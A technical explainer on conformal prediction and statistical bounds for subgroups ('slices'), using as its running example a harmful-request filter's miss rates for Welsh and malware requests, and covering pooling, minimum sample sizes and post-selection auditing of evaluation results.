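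The initial threshold in the example is 0.40. The fit lowers it by 0.20 for Welsh requests and raises it by 0.20 for malware requests. Welsh malware requests receive both adjustments, so their threshold stays at 0.40. The table compares the result with other rules, with each cell's miss rate in brackets.

| Rule | Welsh malware | English malware | Other Welsh | Whole Welsh slice | Whole malware slice |
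| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest threshold for every request | 0.25 (5%) | 0.25 (5%) | 0.25 (15%) | 10% | 5% |
| Union | 0.25 (5%) | 0.50 (10%) | 0.25 (15%) | 10% | 7.5% |
| BatchGCP | 0.40 (8%) | 0.60 (12%) | 0.20 (12%) | 10% | 10% |
| Separate threshold per cell | 0.50 (10%) | 0.50 (10%) | 0.17 (10%) | 10% | 10% |

BatchGCP meets both targets exactly, but two of the three cells have a miss rate of 12%. A guarantee for two slices doesn't extend to their parts, so a developer who cares about English malware has to list it as a slice. The miss rate over all three cells is 10.7%, also above the target, because Welsh malware counts towards both slices but only once towards the total. Aldirawi and Guo note that guarantees for overlapping slices don't generally imply one for the whole population, and that a developer can get one by adding the whole population to the list of slices.

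The 12% and 8% cells also show how a rule can meet a slice's target by being too lax at some thresholds and too strict at others. Jung and colleagues mention the extreme case of a rule that randomly returns either every answer or none. Their second algorithm, BatchMVP, prevents this by requiring the target coverage among examples that share both a slice and a threshold, which is called multivalid coverage. It restricts thresholds to a finite set of values and looks for a slice and a value at which coverage is off target. It then shifts the threshold for those examples until their coverage is right, and repeats. Each substantial correction lowers the pinball loss by at least some minimum amount, so the process must stop. In the example, it would end with the thresholds in the last row of the table, apart from rounding.

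Both algorithms' guarantees hold with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. The proofs assume that examples are independent and that scores don't bunch together in a narrow range. The developer can ensure the second condition by adding a little random noise to the scores. On US census data from ten states, with slices defined by race and gender, both algorithms came much closer to the target in each slice than a single threshold or the strictest-threshold rule did. Calibration on tens of thousands of examples took a few seconds.

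### Including the new request in the fit

A fitted rule balances misses and blocks exactly on the calibration requests, so it also fits the peculiarities of those requests. Its miss rate is therefore likely to be higher on new requests, especially with many slices and few examples. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) reports this effect in a simulation with a 90% coverage target. The joint fit of Jung and colleagues fell noticeably short of that target when there was one adjustment for every 10 or 20 calibration examples.

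Their remedy is to include the new request in the fit. For a harmful-request filter, the procedure has four steps:

1. Assume that the new request is harmful.
2. Add it, with its rating, to the harmful calibration requests.
3. Fit the adjustments for all slices to the enlarged set.
4. Let the request through only if its rating is below its own fitted threshold.

If the new request is harmful, it is exchangeable with the calibration requests, and the fit uses it in the same way. The balance between misses and blocks now holds over all n+1 requests, so at most 10% of those in each slice fall below their thresholds, and the new request is no more likely to be among them than any other in its slice. For prediction sets, the developer repeats the procedure for each candidate answer and keeps the answers whose scores are at or below their fitted thresholds. Split conformal prediction is the special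 case in which the only slice is the whole population.

This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any overlap between slices. However, it holds only on average over calibration sets, while the guarantee of Jung and colleagues applies to most individual calibration sets. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage stayed close to the target across calibration sets, but they don't prove that it always will.

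Coverage can exceed the target because some ratings fall exactly on the fitted thresholds, and the method counts those requests as blocked. For continuous scores, the excess in a slice is at most the number of slices divided by (n+1)p, where n is the number of calibration examples and p is the slice's share of the population. With 20 slices and 2,000 calibration examples, this limit is 20 percentage points for a slice with 5% of the population, so it doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every request in that slice. If the developer calibrated that slice separately on its roughly 100 examples, the excess would be at most one percentage point. A randomised version of the method gives exactly the target coverage in every slice.

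The method also requires a new calculation for every request. In principle, this means a separate fit for each possible score, but Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids most of this work. BatchGCP instead fits its adjustments once and then only adds them up for each request.

### Slices as reweightings

Gibbs and colleagues derive their method by treating a slice as a weight of 1 for the inputs inside it and 0 for the rest, as Lee and Ren do. Coverage is exactly 1−α under a weighting w(x) if

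E[w(X) · (1{covered} − (1−α))] = 0,

where 1{covered} equals 1 if the prediction set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. Requiring the equation for every weight function would demand coverage at every single input, while requiring it only for a constant weight gives the marginal guarantee.

Between these extremes, the developer chooses a finite list of functions, and the method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α for every non-negative weighting that is a weighted sum of those functions. If the list consists of slices, the guarantee therefore covers more than the slices themselves. In the example, if each Welsh request gets a weight of 2 and each malware request a weight of 1, Welsh malware gets a weight of 3. With the fitted thresholds, the weighted miss rate is (3 × 8% + 1 × 12% + 2 × 12%)/6, which is again 10%. No weighted sum of the two slices gives all three cells equal weight,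 which is why the overall miss rate could be 10.7%.

The list can also include smooth weights, such as weights that peak around a certain type of input and fade with distance. But if it contains as many independent functions as there are examples in the fit, the fitted thresholds pass through every score and the prediction set contains every answer. For richer classes of functions, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the fit smooth. Coverage then no longer matches the target exactly, but they show how to estimate the deviation for a given weighting.

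### Slices that depend on the true answer

Jung et al. and Gibbs et al. define slices by the input alone, but a filter's miss rate is measured only on harmful requests, a slice defined by the correct label. A filter can therefore have a high miss rate even when coverage within a topic is high. Suppose 10% of malware-related requests are harmful and the rest are ordinary security questions. If a classifier's prediction sets contain the correct label for 95% of these requests, all the errors could still fall on harmful requests, and the filter would miss half of them.

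The examples so far avoided this problem by using only harmful requests for calibration, which is enough when "harmful" is the only answer that needs a guarantee. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) gives a general method for overlapping slices that depend on the input, the right answer or both.

The filter can't look up which slices a new request belongs to, because they depend on the right answer, which nobody knows. The method instead tests each candidate answer with the threshold that would apply if that answer were right. It tests "harmful, malware" with the threshold for harmful malware requests, and "harmless" with the threshold for harmless ones. A set covers the right answer if that answer passes its test, which uses the threshold for the request's actual slices.

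When human annotators assign the hazard categories and the filter cannot reliably infer them from the text, the filter has to block a request if any harmful category remains in the prediction set. If the classifier gives only one overall harmfulness rating, this amounts to applying the strictest category's threshold to every request. Separate thresholds are useful here only if the classifier also rates each category separately.

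Like BatchGCP, Kandinsky prediction minimises the pinball loss once, before deployment, but its adjustments apply to pairs of inputs and answers. If the slices are disjoint, the fit gives each slice its own threshold and reproduces Mondrian calibration, except for a small correction for sample size. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the coverage error in every slice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, which is the best possible rate. Jung and colleagues' bound shrinks only with the fourth root, so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many at the square-root rate.

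The Kandinsky bound has a good rate but isn't useful at ordinary sample sizes. With 2,000 calibration examples, a 10% target, a 5% failure probability and a slice that makes up 5% of the population, one term alone allows a coverage error of 119 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 200,000 examples, the same term is 12 points, and another term contains an unspecified constant. Bairaktari and colleagues also extend the method of Gibbs and colleagues to slices that depend on the answer. That version has a much smaller error on average over calibration sets, but it may need a separate fit for every candidate answer to every request.

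They tested the main method on a classifier that detects toxic comments on online articles. The 16 overlapping slices combined eight demographic attributes that a comment might mention with whether the comment was toxic. The method used estimated probabilities of belonging to each slice rather than the attributes themselves. With an average of more than 500 calibration examples per slice, it came closer to the target on average than a single threshold, separate thresholds for toxic and harmless comments, or the strictest-threshold rule. With 250 per slice, separate thresholds for toxic and harmless comments did better than the main method, but they didn't improve with more data because they ignored the demographic attributes.

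### A simulation with 100 calibration examples

Aldirawi and Guo compared cells and unions in a simulation where each example had three yes-or-no labels, giving eight possible answers. The labels were present in 55%, 40% and 18% of examples. There was one slice for each label and one for examples with no labels. The target error rate was 10% in each slice. They ran the simulation 500 times, with 100 calibration examples each time.

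A single threshold left an error rate of 12.1% in the rarest slice. The union reduced it to 6.2%, and separate calibration in all eight cells reduced it to 0.5%. The 0.5% is a sign of failure, because 47.8% of the cells had too few examples and admitted every answer that belonged to them. Separate calibration produced prediction sets containing 6.30 of the eight possible answers on average, compared with 4.59 for the union. Among the four original slices, only 0.1% of the calibrations had too few examples.

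With 6,400 examples, the union's error rate over the whole population was 9.6% with independent labels and 10.2% with correlated labels. The second rate could exceed 10% without violating the guarantee because the whole population wasn't one of the slices.

In a separate study with the same model, Kandinsky prediction's error rate in the rarest slice exceeded the target with few examples, and its overall error rate was still 13.3% with 6,400 examples and independent labels. Aldirawi and Guo also used half the examples to fit the adjustments and the other half to calibrate each slice, then took the union. This restored the guarantee, but with 100 examples in total, the sets contained about 6.0 answers. At that sample size, the plain union was the most practical of the methods with a proven guarantee in each slice.

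### Graded losses and a common threshold

If the loss is graded and the slices depend on the right answer, the union can be too cautious even when all slices need the same threshold. Suppose the possible answers are severity grades 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the prediction set. One slice contains the requests whose true grade is 0 or 2, and the other contains those whose true grade is 1 or 2. Calibration in the first slice uses only grades 0 and 2, so the loss is 2 if the true grade 0 is left out. The final set may also contain grade 1 because of the other slice, which reduces the actual loss to 1. In a version of this example with random scores, Aldirawi and Guo calculate an average loss of 1 during calibration and 0.75 in use.

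They therefore propose an alternative called direct calibration, which measures the loss of the whole prediction set users would receive. It finds the threshold each slice needs on this measure and applies the strictest one to every input. The guarantee still holds in each slice, for the same reason as with the union. In a simulation with 25,600 examples, three yes-or-no labels and a loss that counted wrong labels, direct calibration reduced the average set from 1.58 answers to 1.31. The loss in the worst slice rose from 0.36 to 0.50, just within the target of 0.5.

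Direct calibration did worse on 2,428 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The slices needed very different thresholds, but direct calibration applied a single threshold to every image, and the severe cases determined it. Its sets contained 2.52 of the five grades on average, compared with 2.32 for the union, and its loss for healthy eyes fell to 0.002 against a target of 0.1. Aldirawi and Guo treat these results as descriptive because they couldn't verify that the classifier had been trained on separate images. In one test, they also reserved three quarters of the calibration images for fitting adjustments, which left about 28 severe cases for calibration. This was too few in 98% of repetitions, and direct calibration then returned all five grades for every image, while the union added grades only where the severe slice required them.

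## Slices with few examples: minimum counts and pooling

An important slice can have too few examples to calibrate on its own. Suppose a developer wants a filter to miss at most 5% of harmful requests in every language but has only 12 harmful requests in Welsh. With one threshold per slice, (misses + 1)/(n + 1) must be at most 0.05, where n is the number of harmful requests in the slice. For Welsh, this ratio is 1/13, or 7.7%, even if the filter misses nothing, so no threshold satisfies the condition and the filter has to block every Welsh request.

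### The minimum count

If the maximum loss is 1, the condition requires 1/(n+1) ≤ α, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That is 19 examples for a target of 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. If the maximum loss is B, n must be at least B/α − 1, so a loss that can reach 4 needs 79 examples for a target of 0.05.

Aldirawi and Guo prove that the same minimum applies to every deterministic rule that uses only the slice's own examples. Suppose a developer has 18 harmful requests, all with the maximum rating of 1, and the rule sets a threshold that would let some requests through. If we add a request rated low enough to get through, shuffle all 19 and treat the last as the new request, the low-rated request comes last with probability 1/19. When it does, the rule gets the same 18 ratings, sets the same threshold and misses the new request. The shuffled requests are exchangeable, so the guarantee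 should cover them, but the miss rate is at least 5.3%. To guarantee at most 5%, the rule has to block everything. With 19 calibration requests, the low-rated request comes last with probability 1/20, which is exactly 5%, so the argument no longer rules out a threshold that lets some requests through.

This argument covers calibration requests that show no sign of trouble. Aldirawi and Guo show that the rule must block everything, whatever the calibration requests look like, if the threshold can take any value in an interval and the rule ignores the order of the examples. Their proof adds a request rated just below the threshold the rule sets.

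A randomized rule can avoid the barrier, but not usefully. With nine examples, a filter could block everything with probability one half and otherwise use a threshold calibrated to a 10% target, which gives an average miss rate of at most 5%. The barrier also doesn't apply to rules that use data from other slices. It concerns the worst case over all exchangeable data, so the filter may work well in Welsh, but twelve requests aren't enough to establish that without further assumptions.

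Just above the minimum count, the average miss rate can still fall well below the target because ranks must be whole numbers. With 38 examples and a 5% target, the filter isn't allowed to miss any calibration request, so its average miss rate is only 1/39, or 2.6%. For pass-or-fail losses, Aldirawi and Guo prove that no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the examples can avoid this shortfall in the worst case. Their results assume that the developer fixed the target in advance, so they don't cover a developer who relaxes a slice's target after seeing how few examples it has.

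### The spread at the minimum count

With 19 harmful requests in the calibration set, the filter's threshold is the lowest rating among them. Its miss rate averages 5% over calibration sets, which meets the 95% coverage guarantee, but the true miss rate for a single set can be higher. It exceeds the 5% target in 38% of calibrations. It exceeds 10% if all 19 requests come from the highest-rated 90% of harmful requests, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%.

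Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that a class with ten calibration examples and a 90% coverage target has a 10.7% chance of true coverage below 80%.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for the individual predictor being used. It is intended for uses such as aircraft design, where some regions of the aircraft have few data points.

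For a high-probability guarantee, the developer needs enough examples that seeing no misses would be unlikely if the true miss rate were above the target. At 95% confidence, this means (1−α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where α is the target miss rate and n is the number of examples.

| Target | Fewest examples for a guarantee on average | Chance, at that count, that the true rate is over twice the target | Fewest examples for 95% confidence, with no misses |
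| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 13.5% | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 13.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 13.5% | 2,995 |

The last column also applies to an evaluator who tests a system with fixed settings. After 59 independent tests without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson bound is just below 5%. If one test fails, the evaluator needs 93 tests in total to get the bound below 5%.

The developer could reach 59 by finding another 47 harmful Welsh requests. For a rarer slice or a stricter target, there may not be enough data, and the developer then has to use data from other slices as well.

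### Clustering slices with similar scores

Ding and colleagues studied classifiers that sort images into as many as 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, a single threshold gave prediction sets that contained the right answer 89.8% of the time overall, against a target of 90%. But coverage was only 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. When there is too little data for separate thresholds, Ding and colleagues propose sharing thresholds among classes whose scores have similar distributions:

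1. Split the calibration examples at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile, and group classes with similar quantiles.
3. In the second part, compute one threshold for each cluster from all its examples.

If a class has too few examples in the first part to estimate its highest quantile, it goes into a "null" cluster. Classes in this cluster get a global threshold, computed from all the examples in the second part.

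The split keeps the grouping independent of the scores that set the thresholds, so coverage is at least 1−α on average within each cluster other than the null cluster. For a single class, the guarantee depends on how similar the true score distributions of the clustered classes are. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between two score distributions is the largest difference, over all possible thresholds, between the shares of scores at or below the threshold. If this distance is at most ε for every pair of classes in a cluster, their coverages differ by at most ε. The cluster's coverage is an average over its classes, so each class has coverage of at least 1−α−ε.

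Nobody knows ε, and it is hard to estimate from a small slice. If a developer draws 20 examples from the same distribution as the rest of the cluster, the observed distance will still be 0.29 or more about 5% of the time. Measuring a slice's distance from a known distribution to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 examples, and a slice with that many examples can have its own threshold. In *pintervals*, an R package that includes clustered calibration, Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) mention grouping slices directly by this distance, but the estimates of it are just as noisy.

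In the experiments, clustering helped most when each class had about 20 to 75 examples. The table gives results for ImageNet with a 90% coverage target, using one minus the predicted probability as the score. The gap is the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and the target. The number in brackets is the average size of the prediction sets.

| Average examples per class | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
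| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.2 points (1.9) | 7.7 points (354.4) | 4.9 points (2.5) |
| 20 | 5.2 points (1.9) | 5.4 points (23.0) | 3.9 points (2.7) |
| 50 | 5.3 points (1.9) | 3.4 points (5.1) | 3.1 points (2.6) |
| 75 | 5.2 points (1.9) | 2.8 points (4.2) | 2.8 points (2.7) |

Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold if most classes have fewer than about ten examples, and consider a separate threshold for each class a good choice once the rarest class has about 100. The average count can be misleading when class sizes are uneven. On a collection of plant and animal photographs with an average of 75 examples per class, separate thresholds produced sets averaging 55 answers, while clustering produced sets averaging 3.8.

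The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of thresholds. On ImageNet with 20 examples per class, a single threshold had a coverage gap of only 2.6 points when used with a score designed to make coverage more even across inputs. Clustering had the same gap. However, the prediction sets with this score contained about 26 answers.

At a 5% target, a slice needs at least 19 examples in the first part of the data to join a cluster. The Welsh slice has fewer, so it would go into the null cluster and get the global threshold, with no guarantee of its own.

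The developer could instead choose a cluster by judgement, before looking at any ratings. Suppose the developer groups Welsh with five other languages that are similarly rare in the classifier's training data and have 187 harmful requests between them. The cluster then has 199 harmful requests, so the filter may miss nine of them, and its threshold is the tenth-lowest rating in the cluster. If each language's share of the cluster is the same in use as in the calibration set, the miss rate over the whole cluster is at most 5% on average.

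Welsh makes up only 6% of the cluster, so this guarantee allows its miss rate to be as high as 83%. In a less extreme case, the filter might miss 20% of harmful Welsh requests and 4% of those in the other languages, and the average would still be just under 5%, which meets the guarantee. Pooling gives the developer a usable filter instead of one that blocks every Welsh request, but the Welsh miss rate now depends on an untested judgement about similarity.

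### Shrinking thresholds toward the global one

Instead of assigning a slice to a cluster, a developer can move its threshold part of the way toward the global one. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, used

shrunken threshold = w · (slice threshold) + (1−w) · (global threshold), where w = n/(n+50).

With 450 examples, a slice's own threshold gets 90% of the weight. With 50 examples, it gets half.

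The test used a survey that asked Americans what effect they expected AI to have, with five possible answers from very positive to very negative. The 4,591 respondents fell into 12 slices by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration examples each, and the coverage target was 90%. With the strongest predictor, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered slices averaged 13.5 percentage points with a single threshold, 14.7 with separate thresholds and 13.3 with shrunken ones.

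Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds do not dependably fix uneven coverage, but much of the measured gap is probably noise. The smallest slices had only about 30 test respondents, so their measured coverage would have a standard error of more than five points even if true coverage were 90%. When they averaged each slice's coverage over 100 random splits, coverage under the single threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. Black college graduates, with 45 calibration examples, had the lowest coverage. Separate thresholds raised it from 86.7% to 92.5% but added 0.44 answers to the slice's average prediction set. With shrinking, the largest increase in any slice was 0.16 answers.

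Rafe and Das include shrinking as an empirical comparison but prove no theorem about it. A shrunken threshold lies between the slice's own threshold and the global one, so its miss rate lies between the miss rates those two thresholds give. If the global threshold is reliably stricter, shrinking makes the filter more cautious and the slice keeps its guarantee. If the classifier underrates harm in the slice, the global threshold is too lax and shrinking removes the guarantee. Suppose the Welsh slice has 50 harmful requests and its own threshold is 0.2, while the global threshold is 0.5. Shrinking halfway gives a threshold of 0.35, and the filter then misses every harmful Welsh request rated between 0.2 and 0.35, which the slice's own threshold would have caught.

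Below the minimum count, the shrunken threshold depends on an arbitrary default. With 12 Welsh requests, the slice's own threshold is 0, because the filter has to block everything. The formula then gives 81% of the global threshold, whatever ratings the 12 requests received. If the developer expressed the same ratings as log-odds, the default would be minus infinity, and the filter would block everything even after shrinkage.

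### Treating the slices as a random sample

Sometimes a developer has no examples from a slice, such as a language new to the filter. Pooling requests from other languages and calibrating as usual doesn't give a valid guarantee, because requests in the same language resemble each other. A set of 3,000 requests from 30 languages may reveal little about how much the filter's errors vary between languages.

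Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solve this by treating the languages themselves as exchangeable, as well as the requests within each language. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives each of K calibration slices a total weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among its examples. It reserves the remaining 1/(K+1) for the new slice and treats that slice's unknown scores as infinitely bad. For the filter, the condition becomes

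(sum of the K slices' miss rates + 1)/(K+1) ≤ α.

With 30 languages and a 5% target, the miss rates can add up to at most 0.55, an average of 1.8% per language. This limit comes from the conformal risk control formula, with slices in place of examples. The minimum count therefore applies to slices, so the developer needs at least 19 languages, however many requests each has.

Reserving weight for the new slice matters when there are few calibration slices. In a simulation with an 80% coverage target and ten calibration groups of two examples each, hierarchical conformal prediction covered 85.5% of new observations. An older method that averages the groups' score distributions without reserving that weight covered 76.6%. With 50 groups of five examples each, the two methods covered 81.3% and 79.5%.

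The guarantee covers a new request from a new language, on average over the languages that might come next. The filter could miss 55% of harmful requests in one calibration language and none in the other 29 and still satisfy the condition. It could also miss every harmful request in one new language out of 20. For data with several answers to the same input, Lee and colleagues offer a stronger variant that controls the second moment of the error rate across inputs instead of only its mean.

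A developer who has 12 Welsh requests would have to discard them to use the original method, since it assumes an unseen slice. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, show how to use them. Their procedure is for numerical predictions, but its steps carry over to the filter:

1. Keep the languages with more than 12 requests as references, and use the smaller ones to train a general predictor.
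2. Choose one reference language at random as a "donor", assign its number of requests to Welsh, and remove it from the references.
3. Use six requests from Welsh, and six from each reference language, to adjust the scores to that language.
4. Set the threshold from the remaining requests, giving each language equal weight and treating the Welsh requests that the developer hasn't yet seen as infinitely bad.

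With the borrowed size, Welsh is treated like the other languages, except that most of its requests are still unseen. Suppose there are 30 eligible languages and the donor has 106 requests. After the donor is removed, Welsh and the 29 reference languages each have a weight of 1/30. The adjustment uses six of the 106 Welsh requests, leaving 100, of which six others are observed and 94 are unseen. The unseen requests take up 94% of 1/30, or 3.1%, leaving 1.9% for misses. The original method, without any Welsh data, would leave 1.8%. The six observed scores therefore hardly change the threshold, and any large gain has to come from the adjustment in step 3. For example, if the classifier generally underrates harm in Welsh, the six requests used in the adjustment may be enough to correct part of the bias.

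Coverage for the next observation is at least 1−α if the slices are exchangeable, the observations within each slice are independent draws from one distribution, and the number of examples in a slice carries no information about that distribution. The guarantee is still an average over the slices that could have been drawn instead of Welsh.

The assumption that a slice's size is unrelated to its difficulty is doubtful for safety data. Welsh is rare in the calibration set partly because there is little Welsh text online, which probably also makes the classifier worse at rating Welsh. The reference languages all have more examples, so they may be easier for the classifier. If so, a threshold based on them would be too lax for Welsh. The original method allows size and difficulty to be related, but it requires the new slice to be a typical draw from the same population. A developer who applies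 the method to a slice because that slice is unusual violates this requirement.

### Partial pooling of evaluation results

An evaluator who reports failure rates for a fixed system can pool results across slices with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model treats the slices' true failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which the evaluator estimates from all the slices. Each slice's estimate then combines its own results with that distribution, an approach called partial pooling.

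*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses a Bayesian hierarchical model to compare two classifiers across many datasets, and reports a lower estimation error than with separate averages. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies hierarchical models to language-model benchmarks and clusters the prompts by their numerical representations. Bayesian methods don't have to pool, however. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a separate distribution for each prompt, so results on one prompt don't affect the estimate for another.

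The filter from the earlier example misses 20% of harmful requests in Welsh and 4% in the other languages. The evaluator doesn't know these rates, but tests the filter on 12 fresh harmful requests in Welsh and finds that it misses one. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the Welsh miss rate, at 95% confidence, is 34%, which is correct but not very informative.

Suppose the evaluator also has extensive results from other languages, whose miss rates average 4% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. A Beta(4, 96) distribution describes them well, and gives them the same influence as 100 additional Welsh tests with four misses. After k misses in n Welsh tests, the distribution for the Welsh rate is Beta(4+k, 96+n−k). Its mean is

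(4+k)/(100+n) = n/(n+100) · (Welsh miss rate observed) + 100/(n+100) · 4%,

which has the same form as the formula for shrunken thresholds. For one miss in 12 tests, the mean is 5/112, or 4.5%, and the model gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 8.1%.

Pooling has reduced the upper limit from 34% to 8.1%, but the true rate is 20%. A filter with a 20% miss rate misses at most one request in 12 about 27% of the time, so the evaluator wasn't especially unlucky. Even four misses in 12 would raise the upper limit to only 11.5%. With 1,000 Welsh tests and 200 misses, the mean would rise to 18.5%, but an evaluator with that much data wouldn't need to pool.

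If the Welsh rate were a random draw from the distribution estimated from the other languages, the upper limit would be right for 95% of such draws. This guarantee is an average over slices and depends on the statistical model. The Clopper-Pearson bound holds whatever the Welsh rate is, as long as the tests are independent draws from the Welsh slice. An evaluator can report both figures so that readers can see how much of the apparent precision comes from other languages. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit for small AI evaluations, settles on frequentist methods but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for the Bayesian approach.

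The common distribution is also hard to estimate from a few slices. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) pools prior beliefs obtained from language models rather than evaluation results, but the statistical problem is similar. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so when the variation between groups was known, but coverage fell as low as 68% when that variation had to be estimated from two groups.

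The same paper reports that pooling failed on a diabetes dataset when all the groups came from one vendor. Coverage fell from 64% to 12% because the groups shared a bias that pooling couldn't remove. Groups in a safety evaluation can also share a bias. For example, if an evaluator machine-translates the test requests for every language from English, the requests may all be easier to recognise than those from real users. Adding more languages would then narrow the intervals around the wrong rates.

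## Slices nobody has named: searching, auditing and learned groupings

The methods so far start from a list of slices and give no guarantee for a slice missing from that list. Evaluators therefore also search their test results for bad slices that aren't listed, for example by grouping similar prompts and looking for the groups with the most failures. Some of these slices will look bad only by chance.

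### The worst of 200 clusters

Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 test prompts into 200 clusters of 50, and the true failure rate is 5% in every cluster, so there is no bad slice to find. The average cluster has 2.5 failures, but each cluster has a 1.2% chance of seven or more, an observed rate of at least 14%. The evaluator should therefore expect about two such clusters and has a 91% chance of seeing at least one.

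A confidence bound doesn't help if the evaluator computes it as though the cluster were the only one. For seven failures in 50, the lower Clopper-Pearson bound is 6.8%, the failure rate at which seven or more failures would have a probability of 5%. The evaluator would therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the cluster's failure rate is at least 6.8%, when the true rate is lower.

The clusters that look safest have the opposite problem. If the true failure rate were 10% everywhere, about one of the 200 clusters would show no failures in testing, and its upper bound would be 5.8%. A developer who used that bound to exempt the cluster from human review would be relying on a bound below the true rate.

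Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it in clinical trials, where researchers pick a subgroup of patients because a treatment seems to have an extreme effect on them. The estimated effect is then biased toward the extreme, and a confidence interval that doesn't account for the search contains the true effect less often than it should.

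### Searching one half of the data and testing on the other

The simplest valid remedy is to split the test results at random. The evaluator can search the first half in any way, including by reading the failures or asking a language model to explain them. The search must produce a rule that determines whether any given prompt belongs to the slice. The evaluator then applies the rule to the second half and computes the bound using only the prompts that belong to the slice. Because these prompts had no influence on the choice of slice, the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid. If the evaluator carries five slices forward, the Bonferroni correction divides δ by five, however many candidates the evaluator examined in the first half.

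Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for estimating the failure rate. In the example above, only about 25 prompts per cluster remain for the second half. One failure in 25 gives an upper bound of 17.6%, while two failures in 50 give 12.1%. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for the winner's curse in randomized experiments, adds that selecting with only half the data may also lead to the wrong winner. Evaluators can recover some precision by cross-fitting, in which they swap the two halves and average the results. With slices, this makes sense only if both halves lead to the same slice. Otherwise, the average mixes the failure rates of two different slices.

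Other corrections use all the data for both steps. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) proposes two such corrections, which estimate the selection bias by resampling and remove it, but their guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples.

An evaluator who fixed the clusters before looking at any failures doesn't need to split the data. A Bonferroni correction over all 200 clusters is valid and can be more sensitive than splitting. Suppose one cluster has a true failure rate of 20% and the rest have 5%. With an overall δ of 0.05, the evaluator can show that a cluster's rate is above 5% if it has at least ten failures in 50, and the bad cluster has a 56% chance of reaching ten. If the evaluator splits the data and carries the five worst clusters forward, the chance of detecting the bad one is about 40%. Splitting is most useful when the evaluator can't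 list the candidates in advance.

### An audit of a language model's errors

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply this kind of split to language models. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether the input is long. In the first half of the data, it compares the error rates of questions with and without each property. It also shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the questions many times to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. JANUS confirms a property that stands out from the shuffled results if the second half shows a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction.

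In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in documents containing several linked tables, and it got 58 of 160 questions wrong. The error rate was 65% when the model had to follow a long chain of lookups and 7.5% otherwise. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which involved long chains.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples of 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2, two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that no property raised the error rate, because the samples were small. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a property that raised the error rate by 15 points in only 9.7% of runs with the MuSiQue settings and 3.8% with the LongBench settings. The difference had to be roughly 36 points for MuSiQue and 46 for LongBench before JANUS confirmed it in about 80% of runs.

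False alarms were less common, but Repantis and colleagues don't prove a limit on their rate. When they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% of runs for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench. With the same check on the second half, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, did so in 1.6% and 1.4% of runs.

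### One bound for a whole class of subsets

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) computes bounds that hold for every slice in a large class at once, without splitting the data. An evaluator can then look at all the results, pick the worst slice and still trust its bound. The class has to be fixed in advance, but it can be infinite, as with all intervals of a numerical feature.

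The method relies on the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data. To get upper bounds on failure rates from n test results, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw n results at random from the n available, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each slice, calculate how far its failure rate in the new sample falls below its rate in the original data. Multiply this by a weight that is smaller for smaller slices, and record the largest value over all slices.
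3. Repeat this several hundred times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
4. Divide that percentile by each slice's weight, and add the result to the slice's observed failure rate.

The new samples differ from the original data roughly as the original data differ from the population. The largest weighted error over all slices is therefore below the 95th percentile in about 95% of audits, and in those audits all the bounds hold simultaneously.

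Without the weights, the smallest slices would determine the margin for every slice, because the failure rate in a slice of three prompts can swing from 0% to 100% between samples. With the weights that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts in the slice, as it does for an ordinary confidence interval, but only for slices above a minimum size that the evaluator chooses. Below that size the margin grows quickly, and a slice half the minimum size gets four times the margin of one at the minimum.

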